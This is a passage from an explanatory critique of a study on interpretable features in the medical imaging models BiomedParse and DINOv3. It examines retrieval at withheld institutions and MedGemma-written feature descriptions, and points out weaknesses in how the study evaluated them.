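The percentages also make small sets of features look better than they are. With only ten features, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its original AUROC and DINOv3 kept 82.4%. Random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5, would score about 55% on this measure, so the ten features kept about 73% of BiomedParse's advantage over guessing and 61% of DINOv3's.

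### Results at three withheld institutions

The researchers excluded all scans from three institutions, 14.1% of the images, from training. They searched for matches to 1,000 of these images using only the five most active features in each. The average similarity between an image and its matches, measured with the model's original output, was 0.954 for BiomedParse and 0.831 for DINOv3. Searching with the full original output gave 0.976 and 0.895.

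A few features therefore seem to preserve most of what the models use to judge similarity, even for images from new institutions. But the original output may group images by scanner, so a search that returned images from the same scanner could score well. The study also doesn't report the similarity for randomly chosen images, so it's unclear how much of the 0.954 comes from the features. With BiomedParse, even one feature was enough for a similarity of 0.929. These figures don't show whether a feature's label is still right at the new institutions.

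### Checking the written descriptions

For the written labels, Wesp and colleagues chose the 250 features with the highest monosemanticity scores from each model. They selected five varied images from each feature's top 20 and gave them to MedGemma 27B, a medical model that reads images and text, along with records of the scan type, orientation, anatomy and patient. MedGemma then described what the feature represented.

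A separate copy of MedGemma ranked five descriptions, the real one and four from other features, by how well they fitted the same images. It ranked the real description first for 141 of the 250 BiomedParse features (56%) and 170 of the DINOv3 features (68%), compared with 20% expected by chance.

The descriptions clearly contain information about the images. But the judge saw the same images the description was written from, so the test can't show whether the description fits other images that activate the feature. The test also resembles a detection test with easy negatives. If the other four descriptions name the knee, the lungs, the pelvis and the heart, the judge will pick "brain MRI" even for a feature that follows a scan setting. The researchers left the untrained copy out of this test because its features lacked meaningful structure, so we don't know how often descriptions of its features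 would pass.

Giving MedGemma the patients' records can also introduce coincidences. If half the patients in a dataset are over 65, five patients chosen at random will all be over 65 about 3% of the time. That would happen for about 8 of 250 features even if none of them were related to age, and more often if several images came from the same patient. A feature described as "abdominal CT of an elderly patient" might therefore respond to the abdomen but not to age.

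The researchers ran one search with a similar phrase, requesting abdominal CT images from an elderly patient. The search returned abdominal images when it used DINOv3 features but chest images when it used BiomedParse features. Wesp and colleagues say that this method can capture anatomy and scan type, but that matching patient characteristics remains an open problem.

They already have the records to test the descriptions more strictly. They could measure each description's precision and recall on all the images from the withheld institutions, and compare older and younger patients with the same anatomy and scan settings to see whether "elderly" belongs in the label.
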